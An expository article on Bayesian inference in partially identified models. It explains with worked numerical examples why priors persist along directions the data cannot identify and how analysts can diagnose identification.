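# Bayesian inference in partially identified models and priors that data never overrule

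## When data leave part of a parameter undetermined

In a partially identified model, even unlimited data narrow the quantity of interest only to a set of values, not to a single value. Such models are common, arising for example when some people decline to answer a survey or when a medical test's error rates aren't known exactly. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (Tamer and Walker, 2026) lists many more examples from economics, including games with several equilibria, network formation, and choices by people who consider only some of their options. Bayesian inference, which expresses uncertainty as probability and revises it by Bayes' rule, works the same way in these models as in any other. It produces a probability distribution over the unknown quantity whether or not the data can determine its value, and a reader cannot tell from that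 distribution alone how much of it came from the data.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A Bayesian analysis needs two ingredients. The prior is a probability distribution over the unknown quantity, or parameter, and it expresses what the analyst believes before seeing the data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under each possible value of the parameter. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the product so that the total probability is one. The result is the posterior, the analyst's belief after seeing the data. Lee and Gustafson (2024), in *Issues of parameterization and computation for posterior inference in partially identified models*, write the rule in its usual shorthand:

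posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

In most textbook models, the prior matters less and less as data come in. Suppose n independent observations come from a normal distribution with unknown mean φ and variance 1, and the prior for φ is normal with mean m and variance 1. The posterior is then normal with mean (m + n·z̄)/(n + 1), where z̄ is the sample average, and variance 1/(n + 1). The prior counts for as much as one extra observation with the value m. If one analyst uses m = 0 and another uses m = 10, their posterior means differ by 0.1 after 99 observations and by 0.001 after 9,999.

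The same thing happens well beyond the normal case, and Moon and Schorfheide (2009) explain why with a short expansion in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*. The log posterior is the log likelihood plus the log prior plus a constant. The log likelihood of n independent observations is a sum of n terms, so its peak sharpens as n grows, while the log prior is a single term that does not change. Soon nearly all the posterior probability sits in a small region around the peak, where a smooth prior is almost flat, so the likelihood alone determines the posterior's shape.

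The argument that the prior fades as n grows requires the likelihood to curve downwards from its peak in every direction, with curvature that grows with n even in the flattest direction. If the likelihood is exactly flat along some direction, there is no curvature to grow, and the argument no longer gives a reason to expect the prior to fade.

### Identification and the sum example

Exactly flat directions appear when different parameter values predict the same data. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, call two parameter values observationally equivalent if they give the data the same probability distribution. The definition covers every data set that could have arisen, not only the observed one. It groups parameter values into classes whose members no data can distinguish. The model is point-identified if every class has a single member.

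The simplest failure of identification involves two unknown numbers, x and y. Each observation comes from a normal distribution with mean x + y and variance 1. The pairs (3, 4), (0, 7) and (107, −100) all give the same distribution, centred on 7, so observations alone can't tell us which pair is correct, however many we collect. Florens and Simoni use this sum example in passing, and Dufour and Hsiao (2008) use a difference instead of a sum in *Identification*.

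The structural parameter θ is what the analyst wants to know, here the pair (x, y). The identified parameter φ is the function of θ that fixes the distribution of the data, here the sum x + y. Econometricians usually call φ the reduced-form parameter. Unlimited data determine φ exactly. The identified set is the set of all θ compatible with a given φ, which in this example is the straight line of pairs that add up to φ. An unidentified direction is a change in θ that leaves φ the same, such as adding some amount to x and taking the same amount from y, which moves θ along the line.

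Dufour and Hsiao point out that an extra assumption can restore a unique answer. If the analyst knows that y = 3x, a sum of 7 gives x = 1.75 and y = 5.25. But the assumption alone determines which point on the line is chosen, and the observations would fit just as well if it were false.

The example also appears in *Problematic Posteriors*, a chapter of the user's guide to Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian computation. The chapter describes a model with two intercepts where one would do. With no prior on the intercepts, the posterior is an endless ridge whose integral is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution. Putting a standard normal prior on each intercept makes the posterior proper.

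A model is partially identified if its identified set contains more than one value but excludes some that the analyst thought possible beforehand. It is nonidentified if the data exclude none of them. Lee and Gustafson observe that the two do not differ mathematically, since in both the data fail to single out one parameter value, just as a system with too few equations fails to single out one solution. They differ in how much the analyst can still learn, which also depends on the question. In the sum example, the data confine the pair (x, y) to a line but put no bounds on x alone, because every value of x has some y to go with it. If x and y cannot be negative (say they are two weights on the same scale), x must lie between 0 and φ, so x is partially identified too.

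### The interval example

The second recurring case comes from Moon and Schorfheide. Each observation is φ plus random noise with mean zero. The analyst wants θ, which lies between φ and φ + λ, where λ is a known constant. If φ = 2 and λ = 1, the identified set is the interval from 2 to 3. One can also write φ = θ − α, where α is a second unknown between 0 and λ. The interval example is therefore the sum example with one of the two numbers bounded, which restricts θ to a finite interval instead of an infinite line.

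Moon and Schorfheide base the case on a missing-data problem from Imbens and Manski's *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (2004). A variable takes values between 0 and 1, the researcher observes it for a known share p of the population, and nothing else restricts its values among the rest. If μ is the mean among those observed, the overall mean lies between μp, if all the missing values are 0, and μp + 1 − p, if they are all 1. So the lower bound φ is μp, and the interval's length λ is 1 − p.

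If 80 per cent of people respond to a survey with one yes-or-no question, and 60 per cent of those say yes, then the share of the whole population that would say yes is between 48 and 68 per cent. Reporting 60 per cent assumes that people who decline would answer like people who respond. Lee and Gustafson discuss a regression with the same problem, in which the chance that an outcome is missing may depend on the outcome itself. The parameters that describe this dependence concern the values that nobody recorded.

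Sampling error is a separate problem in this survey. If the researcher approaches 1,000 people, the estimate of the lower bound has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. With 100,000 people the standard error falls to about 0.14 points, but the interval from 48 to 68 stays 20 points wide. In *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, Manski credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with the thought experiment behind this separation, which supposes that the researcher already has the full probability distribution of the observations, something no finite sample can supply, and asks what remains unknown. That remainder is the identification problem, and Manski concludes that more data of the same kind cannot solve it. A stronger assumption can shrink the interval, and so can data of another kind, such as a follow-up study that persuades some of the refusers to answer.

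Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, traces such bounds to Corrado Gini in 1921 and Ragnar Frisch in 1934, who bounded the slope of a regression line when the variables contain measurement error. She dates the systematic study of the subject from Charles Manski's work beginning in 1989. Researchers in that tradition start with what they can learn from the data under the fewest assumptions, then add assumptions one at a time and report how much each shrinks the set. Molinari calls the set the "sharp identification region". "Sharp" distinguishes it from larger regions that are easier to compute but include values that the data and assumptions exclude.

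### A test of unknown accuracy

Gustafson (2011), in *On the Behaviour of Bayesian Credible Intervals in Partially Identified Models*, works through a more realistic case. A researcher wants the prevalence r of some trait but sees only the results of an imperfect test. The test's sensitivity is the probability that a person with the trait tests positive, and its specificity is the probability that a person without it tests negative. The share of positive results is then

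r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity)

and this share is the only thing that testing more people can pin down. That leaves one equation with three unknowns. With no information about accuracy, a result of 20 per cent positive is compatible with any prevalence whatever, since a worthless test might come out positive for one person in five regardless of the trait. Now suppose that the researcher is sure that sensitivity is at least 0.7 and specificity at least 0.85. The lowest prevalence that fits comes from a test that misses nobody but gives false positives at the maximum rate, and it is about 6 per cent. The highest comes from a test with no false positives that misses 30 per cent of true cases, and it is about 29 per cent. If only 10 per cent of results are positive, the same formula gives a range from 0 to about 14 per cent, because false positives alone could then account for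 every positive result. Modest knowledge about the test has turned a nonidentified problem into a partially identified one, and a useful one for some purposes: a health authority that would act only if prevalence exceeded 30 per cent has its answer in both cases. If its threshold is 15 per cent, a result of 20 per cent positive leaves it without one.

### What the posterior adds

A Bayesian researcher also works out which prevalences between 6 and 29 per cent are more probable than others. Gustafson does this by putting uniform priors on sensitivity and specificity above their lower bounds, and on the prevalence, then computing the posterior.

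Researchers have long disagreed about how much trouble this should cause. Dennis Lindley remarked in 1971 that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach" (quoted in San Martin and Gonzalez, 2010). He was right about calculation, because a proper prior, meaning one whose total probability is one, leads to a proper posterior whether or not the parameter is identified. Poirier (1998) agrees in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, but points out that some quantities will have a posterior identical to their prior.

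Some Bayesians would rather not use the concept of identification. In *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?*, Gelman (2014) at first proposed to call a Bayesian model identified whenever its posterior is proper. He also gave an example that made this definition awkward. Suppose a parameter between 0 and 1 has a prior that peaks gently at around one half, and the data carry no information about it. The posterior then equals the prior, so it is proper, but Gelman wrote that the parameter sounded nonidentified to him. Readers who replied defended the standard definition, on which a model is nonidentified if two parameter values give the same distribution for the data, and Gelman eventually agreed to drop the word rather than redefine it. He fairly objected that a model can be identified in principle while a particular small data set contains almost no information about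 some parameter, but that is Koopmans's other problem, which more observations solve. Because the standard definition does not involve the prior, it can show which features of a posterior come from the prior alone.

Even infinite data do not fully revise the prior in these models, and Tamer and Walker still list this in 2026 as a possible objection to Bayesian work on them. Gustafson, in *Bayesian inference in partially identified models*, compares a Bayesian and a non-Bayesian researcher with ever larger samples. Both end up with the identified set, but the Bayesian also has a distribution over it, which purports to rank its members by plausibility.

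Suppose the survey's sample is so large that sampling error vanishes, and we want to know whether a majority of the population would say yes. Since 48 per cent of the population has already said yes, there is a majority only if more than a tenth of the refusers would also say yes. An analyst who considers every share of yes among the refusers equally likely puts the probability of a majority at 90 per cent. Another analyst expects refusers mostly to mean no, and uses a prior for that share with density proportional to (1 − share)⁸, which has a mean of 10 per cent. This analyst puts the probability of a majority at 39 per cent. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same data, and more responses from the people who do answer would not bring them any closer, because those responses cannot distinguish between the possible shares among the refusers.

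## Why the prior survives along unidentified directions

Suppose a plane has crashed in one of three regions. The rescuers' prior gives probability 0.5 to region 1, 0.3 to region 2 and 0.2 to region 3. They search only region 1, where a search has an 80 per cent chance of finding the plane if it is there. If the search fails, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of region 1 to 0.17 and raises the other two to 0.50 and 0.33. Region 2 is still one and a half times as probable as region 3, as it was before the search. If the plane is not in region 1, further searches there will take the probabilities towards 0, 0.6 and 0.4 without changing that ratio.

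Wechsler, Izbicki and Esteves published this puzzle as a simple example of nonidentifiability, and San Martín (2018) works through a general version in *Identifiability of structural characteristics*. The ratio between the probabilities of regions 2 and 3 stays fixed because a search of region 1 is certain to fail if the plane is in either one. The likelihood therefore multiplies both probabilities by the same number, and so does the rescaling afterwards. Here θ is the region containing the plane, and φ is whether that region is region 1. The same thing happens in every partially identified model, though showing it for a continuous parameter takes a few lines of algebra.

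### The derivation

The conditional prior p(θ | φ) describes how the prior spreads its probability over the identified set that belongs to a given φ. For the plane, if φ is "not in region 1", the conditional prior gives 0.6 to region 2 and 0.4 to region 3. To see what data do to it, apply Bayes' rule with φ held fixed:

p(θ | φ, data) = p(data | θ, φ) × p(θ | φ) / p(data | φ)

By definition, φ fixes the distribution of the data. Someone who already knows φ can't predict the data any better by learning θ as well, so p(data | θ, φ) is equal to p(data | φ). These two terms cancel, which leaves

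p(θ | φ, data) = p(θ | φ)

This line is exact and holds for any sample size and any proper prior. Improper priors need separate care.

Of course the analyst doesn't know φ, and has only a posterior for it. The posterior of θ is then an average over the values that φ might have, each weighted by its posterior probability:

p(θ | data) = ∫ p(θ | φ) p(φ | data) dφ

Moon and Schorfheide derive the joint posterior as the conditional prior of θ given φ times the posterior of φ, so the data enter only through the second factor. The joint posterior can be sampled by repeatedly drawing φ from its posterior and then θ from the conditional prior at that φ. The first step is ordinary inference in an identified model, where the prior fades as usual, but the second step doesn't use the data.

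The cancellation requires only that θ drop out of the likelihood once φ is given, so it works in the interval example even though θ does not determine φ. When λ = 1, for instance, θ = 2.5 is compatible with any φ between 1.5 and 2.5. If the prior for θ given φ is uniform between φ and φ + 1, and unlimited data show that φ = 2, the posterior of θ is uniform between 2 and 3.

### Conditional independence

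Statisticians often write the cancellation as "data ⊥ θ | φ", which means that the data and θ are independent given φ. Under the model, once φ is known, knowing θ does not help to predict the data. Because independence is symmetric, anyone who accepts this must also accept that, once φ is known, the data do not help to predict θ, which is a fact about the analyst's beliefs. San Martín traces the idea to Dawid's *Conditional Independence in Statistical Theory* (1979), which proposed conditional independence as a common framework for much of statistical inference. Dawid's *Conditional Independence for Statistical Operations* (1980) developed a general calculus of conditional independence and listed parameter identification among its uses.

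San Martín and González (2010), in *Bayesian identifiability*, extend the symmetry by defining a sufficient parameter. Just as a sufficient statistic is a summary of the data that keeps everything relevant to the parameter, a sufficient parameter is a summary of the parameter that keeps everything relevant to the data. In the sum example, x + y is a sufficient parameter. The pair (x + y, x) is also sufficient, but x is redundant. The identified parameter is the smallest sufficient one. If φ were the pair instead, the derivation would still be valid, but it would only establish that data do not change beliefs about x in someone who already knows x.

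Dennis Lindley stated this result in 1971, in the sentence right after his remark that unidentifiability causes no real difficulty. If a parameter does not appear in the likelihood, he wrote, its conditional distribution given the other parameters is the same before and after the data. So he already knew what his critics would later hold against the remark, and did not regard it as a difficulty. Joseph Kadane argued in 1974 that identification is a property of the likelihood, the same for Bayesians as for everybody else, and that one can derive the posterior by working with φ alone. According to *How likelihood and identification went Bayesian*, a history of the two concepts, there was at first no agreement on whether identification involved the prior, the likelihood or the posterior. The derivation supports Kadane, since the step that removes the data from the conditional distribution uses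 only the likelihood.

The posterior mean of any function of θ is the posterior mean of that function's average under the conditional prior, which depends only on φ. San Martín and González therefore want analysts who report a posterior for an unidentified parameter to warn readers that the data updated only φ. The warning is good, but they also claim that such a posterior carries no information about the unidentified parameter, which seems too strong. In one of their examples, the medical test of unknown accuracy, the data can rule out some prevalences once the researcher has bounds on the test's errors, and that is surely information about prevalence. The data can't rank the prevalences that remain once φ is known.

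### Splitting the parameter in two

To use the result in a real model, the analyst has to find φ. Gustafson gives a method, which he calls a transparent parameterization: rewrite θ as two parts, φ and a remainder ν, such that the data are independent of ν given φ, and such that φ alone indexes an ordinary model in which estimates converge on the truth at the usual rate. (He writes φ_I and φ_N for the two parts.)

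To find such a parametrization, we write out the distribution of the observations, collect the functions of the parameters that appear in it, and reduce them until the distribution determines each one uniquely. These functions make up φ, and ν consists of just enough further quantities to recover θ. In the sum example, φ is x + y, and ν could be x, y, or x − y. In the example of the imperfect medical test, φ is the share of positive results, and ν consists of the sensitivity and the specificity.

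Sometimes the original parameters already fall into two groups, those that affect the distribution of the data and those that don't. Gustafson considers a randomised trial in which some participants ignore their assignment. Never-takers refuse the treatment and always-takers obtain it whatever their assignment, while compliers follow theirs. He assumes that nobody does the opposite of what they are assigned. Anyone in the control group who takes the treatment is therefore an always-taker, which gives the share of always-takers and their average response to treatment. Anyone in the treatment group who refuses is a never-taker, which gives the share of never-takers and their average response without treatment. Subtraction then gives the compliers' average responses with and without treatment. These six quantities are φ. The other two parameters are the average response never-takers would have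 with treatment and the average response always-takers would have without it. They don't affect the distribution of the data because nobody in the trial is ever in either situation, but the average effect of treatment in the whole population depends on both.

In other models the analyst has to construct the split between parameters that appear in the likelihood and those that don't. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) does this for a study where some people's test results are missing. Each person belongs to one of four cells, depending on whether their result is recorded or missing and whether it is positive or negative. The data identify the sizes of the two recorded cells, but only the total size of the two missing ones. So the paper replaces the sizes of the two missing cells with their total and s, the fraction of missing results that are positive. The likelihood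 then depends on every parameter except s.

This change of variables shows what the prior on the cells implies. Under a uniform prior over the four cell sizes, s is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of everything else, so it stays uniform however many people the study tests. In the survey with refusers, a uniform prior on s amounts to the prior of the analyst who put the probability of a majority at 90 per cent. An analyst who chose the uniform prior because it seemed to assume little would still be committed to that figure.

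The split is a tool for analysis, and investigators need not use it to choose their prior. Gustafson assumes that they set the prior on quantities that make scientific sense to them, such as prevalence and sensitivity. The conditional prior then follows by a change of variables, and its shape may surprise them.

### The sum example in numbers

In the sum example, let x have a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and let y, independently, have a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 4. The sum then has mean 0 and variance 5. Since x contributes one fifth of that variance, the conditional prior for x given x + y = s is normal with mean s/5 and variance 0.8. The other four fifths of the sum go to y on average, because its prior variance is four times as large.

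Suppose that ten observations, each with variance 1, average 2. The prior on the sum carries as much weight as a fifth of an observation, so the posterior mean of the sum is 20/10.2, or about 1.96, and its variance is 1/10.2, or about 0.098. Averaging the conditional prior over this posterior gives x a mean of 1.96/5, about 0.39, and a variance of 0.8 + 0.098/25, about 0.804. With unlimited data and the same average, the mean of x would be 0.4 and its variance 0.8.

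| Observations, averaging 2 | x + y: mean and variance | x: mean and variance | (4x − y)/5: mean and variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 and 5 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0.8 |
| 1 | 1.67 and 0.83 | 0.33 and 0.833 | 0 and 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.96 and 0.098 | 0.392 and 0.804 | 0 and 0.8 |
| 100 | 1.996 and 0.010 | 0.399 and 0.8004 | 0 and 0.8 |
| unlimited | 2 and 0 | 0.4 and 0.8 | 0 and 0.8 |

The conditional prior contributes 0.8 to the variance of x, and uncertainty about the sum contributes the rest. After ten observations, uncertainty about the sum contributes only 0.004, so another ninety would reduce the variance of x by less than half of one per cent. An analyst who looked only at the posterior of x would not know this and might well collect the other ninety observations.

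The distribution of x changes from mean 0 and variance 1 to mean 0.4 and variance 0.8, even though x is unidentified. Comparing the prior of x with its posterior therefore cannot show whether the data identify x.

### No free lunch

The last column of the table never changes. The quantity (4x − y)/5 is what remains of x after subtracting a fifth of the sum. Its covariance with the sum is (4 × 1 − 1 × 4)/5, which is zero, and for jointly normal quantities zero covariance means independence. Data that inform only the sum can't affect something that is independent of the sum, so this quantity is normal with mean 0 and variance 0.8 before and after any data whatever. We can write

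x = (x + y)/5 + (4x − y)/5

where the observations eventually determine the first term exactly and never touch the second.

Poirier writes that there is "no Bayesian free lunch" because analysing a nonidentified model means accepting some quantities that the data cannot inform. The analyst can still compute a posterior for such a quantity, and software will print it in the same format as the others, but it contains only information from the prior.

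Which quantity the data leave unrevised depends on the prior as well as the model. If x and y had equal prior variances, the unrevised quantity would be (x − y)/2 instead, so nobody can find it from the likelihood alone. Whenever the conditional prior of the unidentified part ν given φ is continuous, one such quantity is the percentile at which ν lies in that conditional prior. This percentile is uniform between 0 and 100 for every value of φ, so it is independent of φ and the data never revise it. In the sum example, it is (4x − y)/5 on another scale. The data may show where the conditional prior is centred and how wide it is, but they never show whether the true value of ν lies in the middle of it or far out in a tail.

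### The limiting posterior

As the sample grows, the posterior of φ concentrates at the true value, and the average in the derivation reduces to a single term. In the limiting posterior, φ is known exactly and θ follows the conditional prior at that φ. Gustafson (2009) studies this limit in *What are the limits of posterior distributions arising from nonidentified models*. The last row of the table gives the limit for the sum example.

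In the trial with non-compliance, Gustafson gives the two unidentified responses independent uniform priors between 0 and 1. If 20 per cent of the population are never-takers and 10 per cent are always-takers, the trial determines the average effect of treatment except for a term equal to 0.2 times the never-takers' unknown response minus 0.1 times the always-takers'. Even in an infinitely large trial of this design, the posterior of the average effect would be a trapezoid 30 percentage points wide, flat over its middle third and sloping down to zero on both sides. The slopes would come entirely from the two uniform priors.

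San Martín and González prove convergence to the limiting posterior for observations that are independent and identically distributed given the parameter. Because the infinite sequence of observations determines φ, the posterior mean of θ converges to the mean of θ given φ. The proof uses the martingale convergence theorem, a standard result about expectations conditioned on increasing amounts of information, and it guarantees convergence with probability one under the analyst's joint distribution for parameters and data. Florens and Simoni warn that this is weaker than convergence at every fixed true value, which can fail in some models. It holds in the normal sum example, and Moon and Schorfheide give smoothness conditions under which one can also bound the error in a finite sample.

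*Estimation Under Ambiguity* argues that a misspecified prior is a greater concern under partial identification than elsewhere. In an identified model, an analyst who doubts their prior can wait for more data to correct it, but under partial identification more data corrects only the part of the prior that concerns φ.

### Agreeing on every observation and disagreeing about x

Bayesians usually answer the complaint that priors are subjective by saying that enough shared evidence brings the beliefs of people with different priors together. The best-known theorem behind this answer, published by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins in 1962, seems at first to conflict with the discussion above.

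QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* states the theorem for two agents who watch the same endless stream of data and assign probabilities P and Q to events in it. Suppose Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Then, with probability one under Q, the agents' forecasts of the whole future stream merge in total variation, so the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero. If P is also absolutely continuous with respect to Q, both agents are certain that this will happen.

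The condition can hold in only one direction. In the sum example, suppose Anna has the prior used above, with x of variance 1 and y of variance 4, and David has the same prior except that he is certain the sum is positive. David is certain that their forecasts will merge, because any event Anna considers impossible is also impossible under his prior. Anna expects them to merge only if the sum is positive, which she gives probability one half. If the sum is −2, her forecasts will eventually centre on −2, while David's can never centre on anything below zero. The theorem applies in neither direction between Anna and someone who is certain that the sum is exactly 7, because that person gives probability one to the running average settling at 7 and Anna gives it probability zero.

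The theorem concerns forecasts of the data stream, which depend only on φ, so neither its condition nor its conclusion restricts what the agents believe about x once they know the sum. Suppose Clara's prior is the same as Anna's except that she expects x to be about 10. At first, Clara expects observations near 10 and Anna expects them near 0. After ten observations that average 2, their forecasts centre on 2.16 and 1.96, and after a thousand they are about 0.002 apart. Their means for x started 10 apart, are now 8 apart, and will stay 8 apart however much more data they see.

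Ben swaps Anna's variances, so that x has variance 4 and y has variance 1. Both priors give the sum mean 0 and variance 5, so Anna and Ben make identical forecasts of the data before the first observation and after every later one. They also start with the same mean for x, 0. As observations averaging 2 accumulate, Anna's mean for x approaches 0.4 and Ben's approaches 1.6. The same evidence has made their best guesses differ, even though neither made a mistake and the data surprised them equally.

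Permanent disagreement can have other causes. Loh and Phelan (2019), in *Dimensionality and Disagreement*, model agents who track a separate probability for each unknown and ignore how the unknowns are related. Two such agents with different priors may disagree forever after seeing identical information, and they disagree more strongly as they receive more of it. Loh and Phelan attribute this to bounded rationality. Anna and Ben, however, keep full joint distributions and apply Bayes' rule exactly. The gap between their means still settles at 1.2, the difference between the means of their conditional priors at a sum of 2.

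Their agreement about the future also extends only to data of the same kind. Suppose that, with the sum already known to be 2, someone builds an instrument that measures x alone, with an error variance of 1. Anna expects its first reading to be near 0.4, and Ben expects it to be near 1.6. The instrument makes x identified, so its readings shrink the gap between their estimates as they would any other difference between priors. Ten readings reduce the gap from 1.2 to about 0.13, and a hundred reduce it to about 0.015.

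## Why beliefs about an unidentified quantity can still move

Data never revise the conditional prior of θ given φ, but analysts usually report the marginal posterior of θ, which averages over φ and can change a good deal. Anna's belief about x changed as the observations came in, and the failed search for the plane made region 2 more probable.

### Dependence in the prior

In the sum example, the observations never measure the difference x − y. Its prior covariance with the sum is the variance of x minus the variance of y, which for Anna is 1 − 4 = −3. When the sum is larger than she expected, she attributes most of the excess to y, so her estimate of x − y falls. Ben swaps the variances, so his covariance is +3 and his estimate rises. A third analyst, Emma, gives each number a variance of 2.5, which makes the covariance zero.

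| | Variances of x and y | x − y before any data | x − y when the sum is known to be 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 and 4 | mean 0, variance 5 | mean −1.2, variance 3.2 |
| Ben | 4 and 1 | mean 0, variance 5 | mean 1.2, variance 3.2 |
| Emma | 2.5 and 2.5 | mean 0, variance 5 | mean 0, variance 5 |

All three analysts start with the same distribution for x − y and the same distribution for the sum, and they see the same data. Those distributions and the data don't determine whose belief about x − y will rise, fall or stay the same. That depends on how each analyst's prior connects x − y to the sum, and the data cannot show which connection is right. Emma's belief about x does move, from mean 0 and variance 2.5 to mean 1 and variance 1.25.

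Koop, Pesaran and Smith (2011), in *On Identification of Bayesian DSGE Models*, state that the posterior of an unidentified parameter must equal its prior when the prior makes the parameter independent of the identified ones and its possible values don't depend on theirs. Independence among the structural parameters isn't enough. Anna, Ben and Emma all treat x and y as independent, but x is still part of the sum.

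### Limits on possible values

A range that depends on φ is technically another form of prior dependence, but it deserves separate treatment because its effect is the same for every analyst.

In the sum example, suppose x and y are two weights on a scale, and an analyst's prior makes them independent and uniform between 0 and 10 kilograms. If many weighings show that the total is 2 kilograms, the posterior of x is uniform between 0 and 2, and its mean drops from 5 to 1. Another analyst might expect x to be most of the total and end up with a mean of 1.8. But anyone who accepts that weights aren't negative must give probability zero to every x above 2. That upper limit comes from the data and an assumption both analysts share, while the distribution below it still comes from each analyst's prior for x given the total.

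Poirier and Tobias (2003) use a less obvious restriction of this kind in *On the Predictive Distributions of Outcome Gains*. They study people who choose whether to join a programme, such as a training course. Each person has one outcome with the programme and another without it, and the gain is the difference. Nobody experiences both, so the correlation ρ between the two outcomes does not appear in the likelihood. The model also contains an unobserved inclination to join, and the data identify its correlations, a and b, with the two outcomes.

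Three correlations cannot take just any values together. If the inclination to join goes closely with both outcomes, the outcomes must also go with each other to some extent. In matrix terms, the table of correlations has to be positive definite, which means that no weighted combination of the three quantities may have a zero or negative variance. For given a and b, this requires ρ to lie between

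ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, ρ must be between 0 and 0.96. If a and b are both zero, the limits are −1 and 1, so the restriction rules out no values of ρ. Poirier and Tobias take the idea of learning about ρ this way from Koop and Poirier's *Learning about the across-regime correlation in switching regression models* (1997).

The spread of gains depends on ρ, although the average gain does not. Suppose both outcomes are normal with variance 1 and the programme raises the average by 0.5. Individual gains then have variance 2 − 2ρ, and the share of people the programme would leave worse off is 36 per cent if ρ = 0 and 4 per cent if ρ = 0.96. With no restriction on ρ, the share could be anything from 0 to 40 per cent. The data can therefore rule out half the range of ρ and still leave much uncertainty about how many people the programme would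 harm.

### Comparing the prior with the posterior

Economists often fit dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which describe a whole economy of people who plan ahead. The equations are usually too complicated to check identification by algebra, so many researchers instead compare each parameter's prior with its posterior and take a clear difference as a sign that the data identify the parameter. This test is faulty. In the examples above, it would indicate that x − y is identified for Anna and Ben but not for Emma, although the likelihood is the same for all three.

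Koop and colleagues show the same fault in a small DSGE model of interest rates, output and inflation. One parameter, a discount factor, multiplies the inflation people expect next period. The model measures each variable as a deviation from its normal level and its shocks are unpredictable, so expected inflation is always zero and the discount factor drops out of the likelihood. However, the model has a unique stable solution only if the discount factor stays within limits that depend on the identified parameters.

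They simulated 10,000 observations from this model and gave the discount factor a normal prior with variance 1. When the prior made the discount factor independent of the other parameters, its posterior variance was 0.52 after 10 observations and 0.41 after 10,000. Part of that fall does not come from the data, because the stability condition cuts off part of the normal prior. When the prior gave the discount factor a correlation of 0.9 with an identified parameter, the posterior variance was 0.30 after 10 observations and 0.13 after 10,000. A researcher who plotted the prior and posterior side by side would see a marked narrowing, and could easily mistake it for evidence that the data are informative about a parameter that never enters the likelihood.

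### Two better indicators

Koop and colleagues propose two replacements, which they call indicators rather than tests. One uses the result that the posterior of an unidentified parameter is its conditional prior averaged over the posterior of φ. The researcher compares the marginal posterior with this average instead of with the original prior. Computing the average takes little extra work, because software that samples from the posterior already supplies draws of φ, so the researcher only has to evaluate the conditional prior at each draw and average the results. If the two curves differ by more than simulation error, the data have informed the parameter directly.

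Anna's averaged conditional prior for x equals her posterior, so the indicator classifies x as unidentified even though her belief about it has changed. In the DSGE simulation, the averaged conditional prior and the posterior coincided for the discount factor under both priors but were far apart for an identified parameter.

The method works only if the researcher averages over parameters that are all identified. Suppose Anna averaged over y instead of the sum. Her prior makes x independent of y, so the averaged conditional prior would be her original prior for x, with mean 0 and variance 1. Because this differs from her posterior, she would wrongly conclude that x is identified. To choose the right parameters, the researcher must already know a good deal about what the model identifies, a difficulty Koop and colleagues acknowledge.

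Their other indicator avoids this by tracking how the posterior's precision (one divided by its variance) changes as the sample grows. If a parameter is identified, precision eventually grows in proportion to the number of observations, so precision per observation settles at a positive constant, whereas precision per observation goes to zero if the parameter is unidentified.

For Anna's x we can calculate this exactly. The average of n observations equals x, plus y, plus sampling error. As a measurement of x it therefore has an error variance of 4 + 1/n, where the 4 is Anna's prior variance for y. Adding the precision of this measurement to the precision of her prior for x gives

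precision of x = 1 + 1/(4 + 1/n)

More observations can remove only the 1/n. The precision starts at 1 and approaches 1.25 without ever passing it.

| Observations | Precision of x + y | Per observation | Precision of x | Per observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10.2 | 1.02 | 1.244 | 0.124 |
| 100 | 100.2 | 1.002 | 1.249 | 0.0125 |
| 10,000 | 10,000.2 | 1.000 | 1.24999 | 0.000125 |

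After one observation the sum and x have the same precision, so a single sample size can't distinguish them. The difference shows only as the sample grows. Koop and colleagues derive the same limit for a regression with two perfectly collinear regressors, of which the sum example is a special case. (Their text describes the precision as declining with sample size, but by their own formula it rises to its limit, and only the precision per observation declines.)

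Researchers can't enlarge a real data set at will, so they simulate a large one from the model and fit the model to increasingly large parts of it. The result applies only near the parameter values used in the simulation, and Koop and colleagues suggest repeating the exercise with other values.

They try this on an equation in which inflation depends on expected inflation, with weight w, and on the output gap (how far output is from its normal level), with slope g. If the output gap depends only on its own previous value, the data identify only a single combination of w and g. In the simulation this combination was 0.3g/(1 − 0.3w), with w = 0.6 and g = 0.9. After 10,000 observations, the variance of w had fallen only from 0.083 under its uniform prior to 0.075. The variance of g fell from 0.1 to 0.009, although g is no more identified than w. This is again because of a limited range: w must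 lie between 0 and 1, so the learned combination confines g to values between about 0.77 and 1.10. A uniform distribution over that interval has a variance of 0.009, so more data would hardly reduce the variance of g further.

If the output gap also depends on its value two periods earlier, w and g are both identified. But when the coefficient on that earlier value was only 0.01, the variance of w after 10,000 observations was still 0.070, compared with 0.0004 when the coefficient was 0.6. In any sample that a researcher can feasibly simulate, a very weakly identified parameter looks much like an unidentified one. This hardly matters to someone deciding how far to trust an estimate from a few hundred observations, but it means that the indicator cannot show whether a parameter is identified in principle.

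### Whether Bayesians need their own definition

Beliefs about unidentified quantities can move, which raises the question of whether the standard definition of identification, based only on the distribution of the data, suits Bayesians. Gelman remarked that a model is identified "in the broadest sense" when its posterior is proper, but a proper posterior only means that Bayes' rule gives an answer. His collaborator Goodrich replied that this would make the word "identified" of little use, since there is no Bayesian inference to discuss without a proper posterior. Gelman also suggested, in *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?*, that identification might be a matter of degree, measured by how far the posterior of a quantity is from its prior. That distance measures how much an analyst's beliefs changed, which can be worth knowing. But as a measure of what the data identify,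 it has the same fault as the economists' plots and would give Anna and Emma different answers about x − y.

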